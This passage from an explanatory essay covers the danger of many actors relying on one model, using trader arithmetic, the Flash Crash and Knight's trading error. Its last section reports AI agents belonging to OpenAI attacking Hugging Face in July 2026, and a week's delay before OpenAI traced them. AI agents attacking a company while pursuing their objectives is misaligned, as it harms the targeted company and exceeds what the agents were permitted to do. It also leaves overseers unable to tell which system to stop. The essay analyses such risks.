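Suppose 1,000 traders each have a 1% chance of misreading a piece of news. If they make their mistakes independently, about 10 will be wrong, and the other 990 can trade against them. If all 1,000 follow one model with the same 1% chance of error, the average number of mistakes is still 10, but 1% of the time everyone is wrong at once and no one is left to trade against them. Scharre makes the same point about soldiers, whose variety protects an army from thousands of identical mistakes.

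Gary Gensler, a former chair of the SEC, has predicted a crisis of this kind. According to an article on Lawfare, a law and national security site, he expects people to look back on a future crash and find that everyone had relied on "one data aggregator or one model". The article calls the Flash Crash a near example, but the official account describes different kinds of programs reacting to one another, with no single model behind them. Markets had also been unsettled since that morning, though the article describes an otherwise normal trading day. Gensler's prediction may be right, but it is supported by the arithmetic of shared errors rather than by the 2010 crash.

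### Tracing an attack by AI agents in July 2026

A recent incident is relevant to correction time but not to software without goals, because the systems involved were pursuing objectives. From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July, a week after it ended.

Staff at Knight and Citigroup connected the unwanted trading with their own firms' systems within minutes. Regulators took almost five months to publish their findings on the Flash Crash, and nobody has traced the pound's fall. The week OpenAI took matters for correction because people don't know which system to switch off until they know which one is responsible. The dates do not show whether the agents' objectives made them harder to trace, or whether OpenAI, like Knight, had signs that nobody read.
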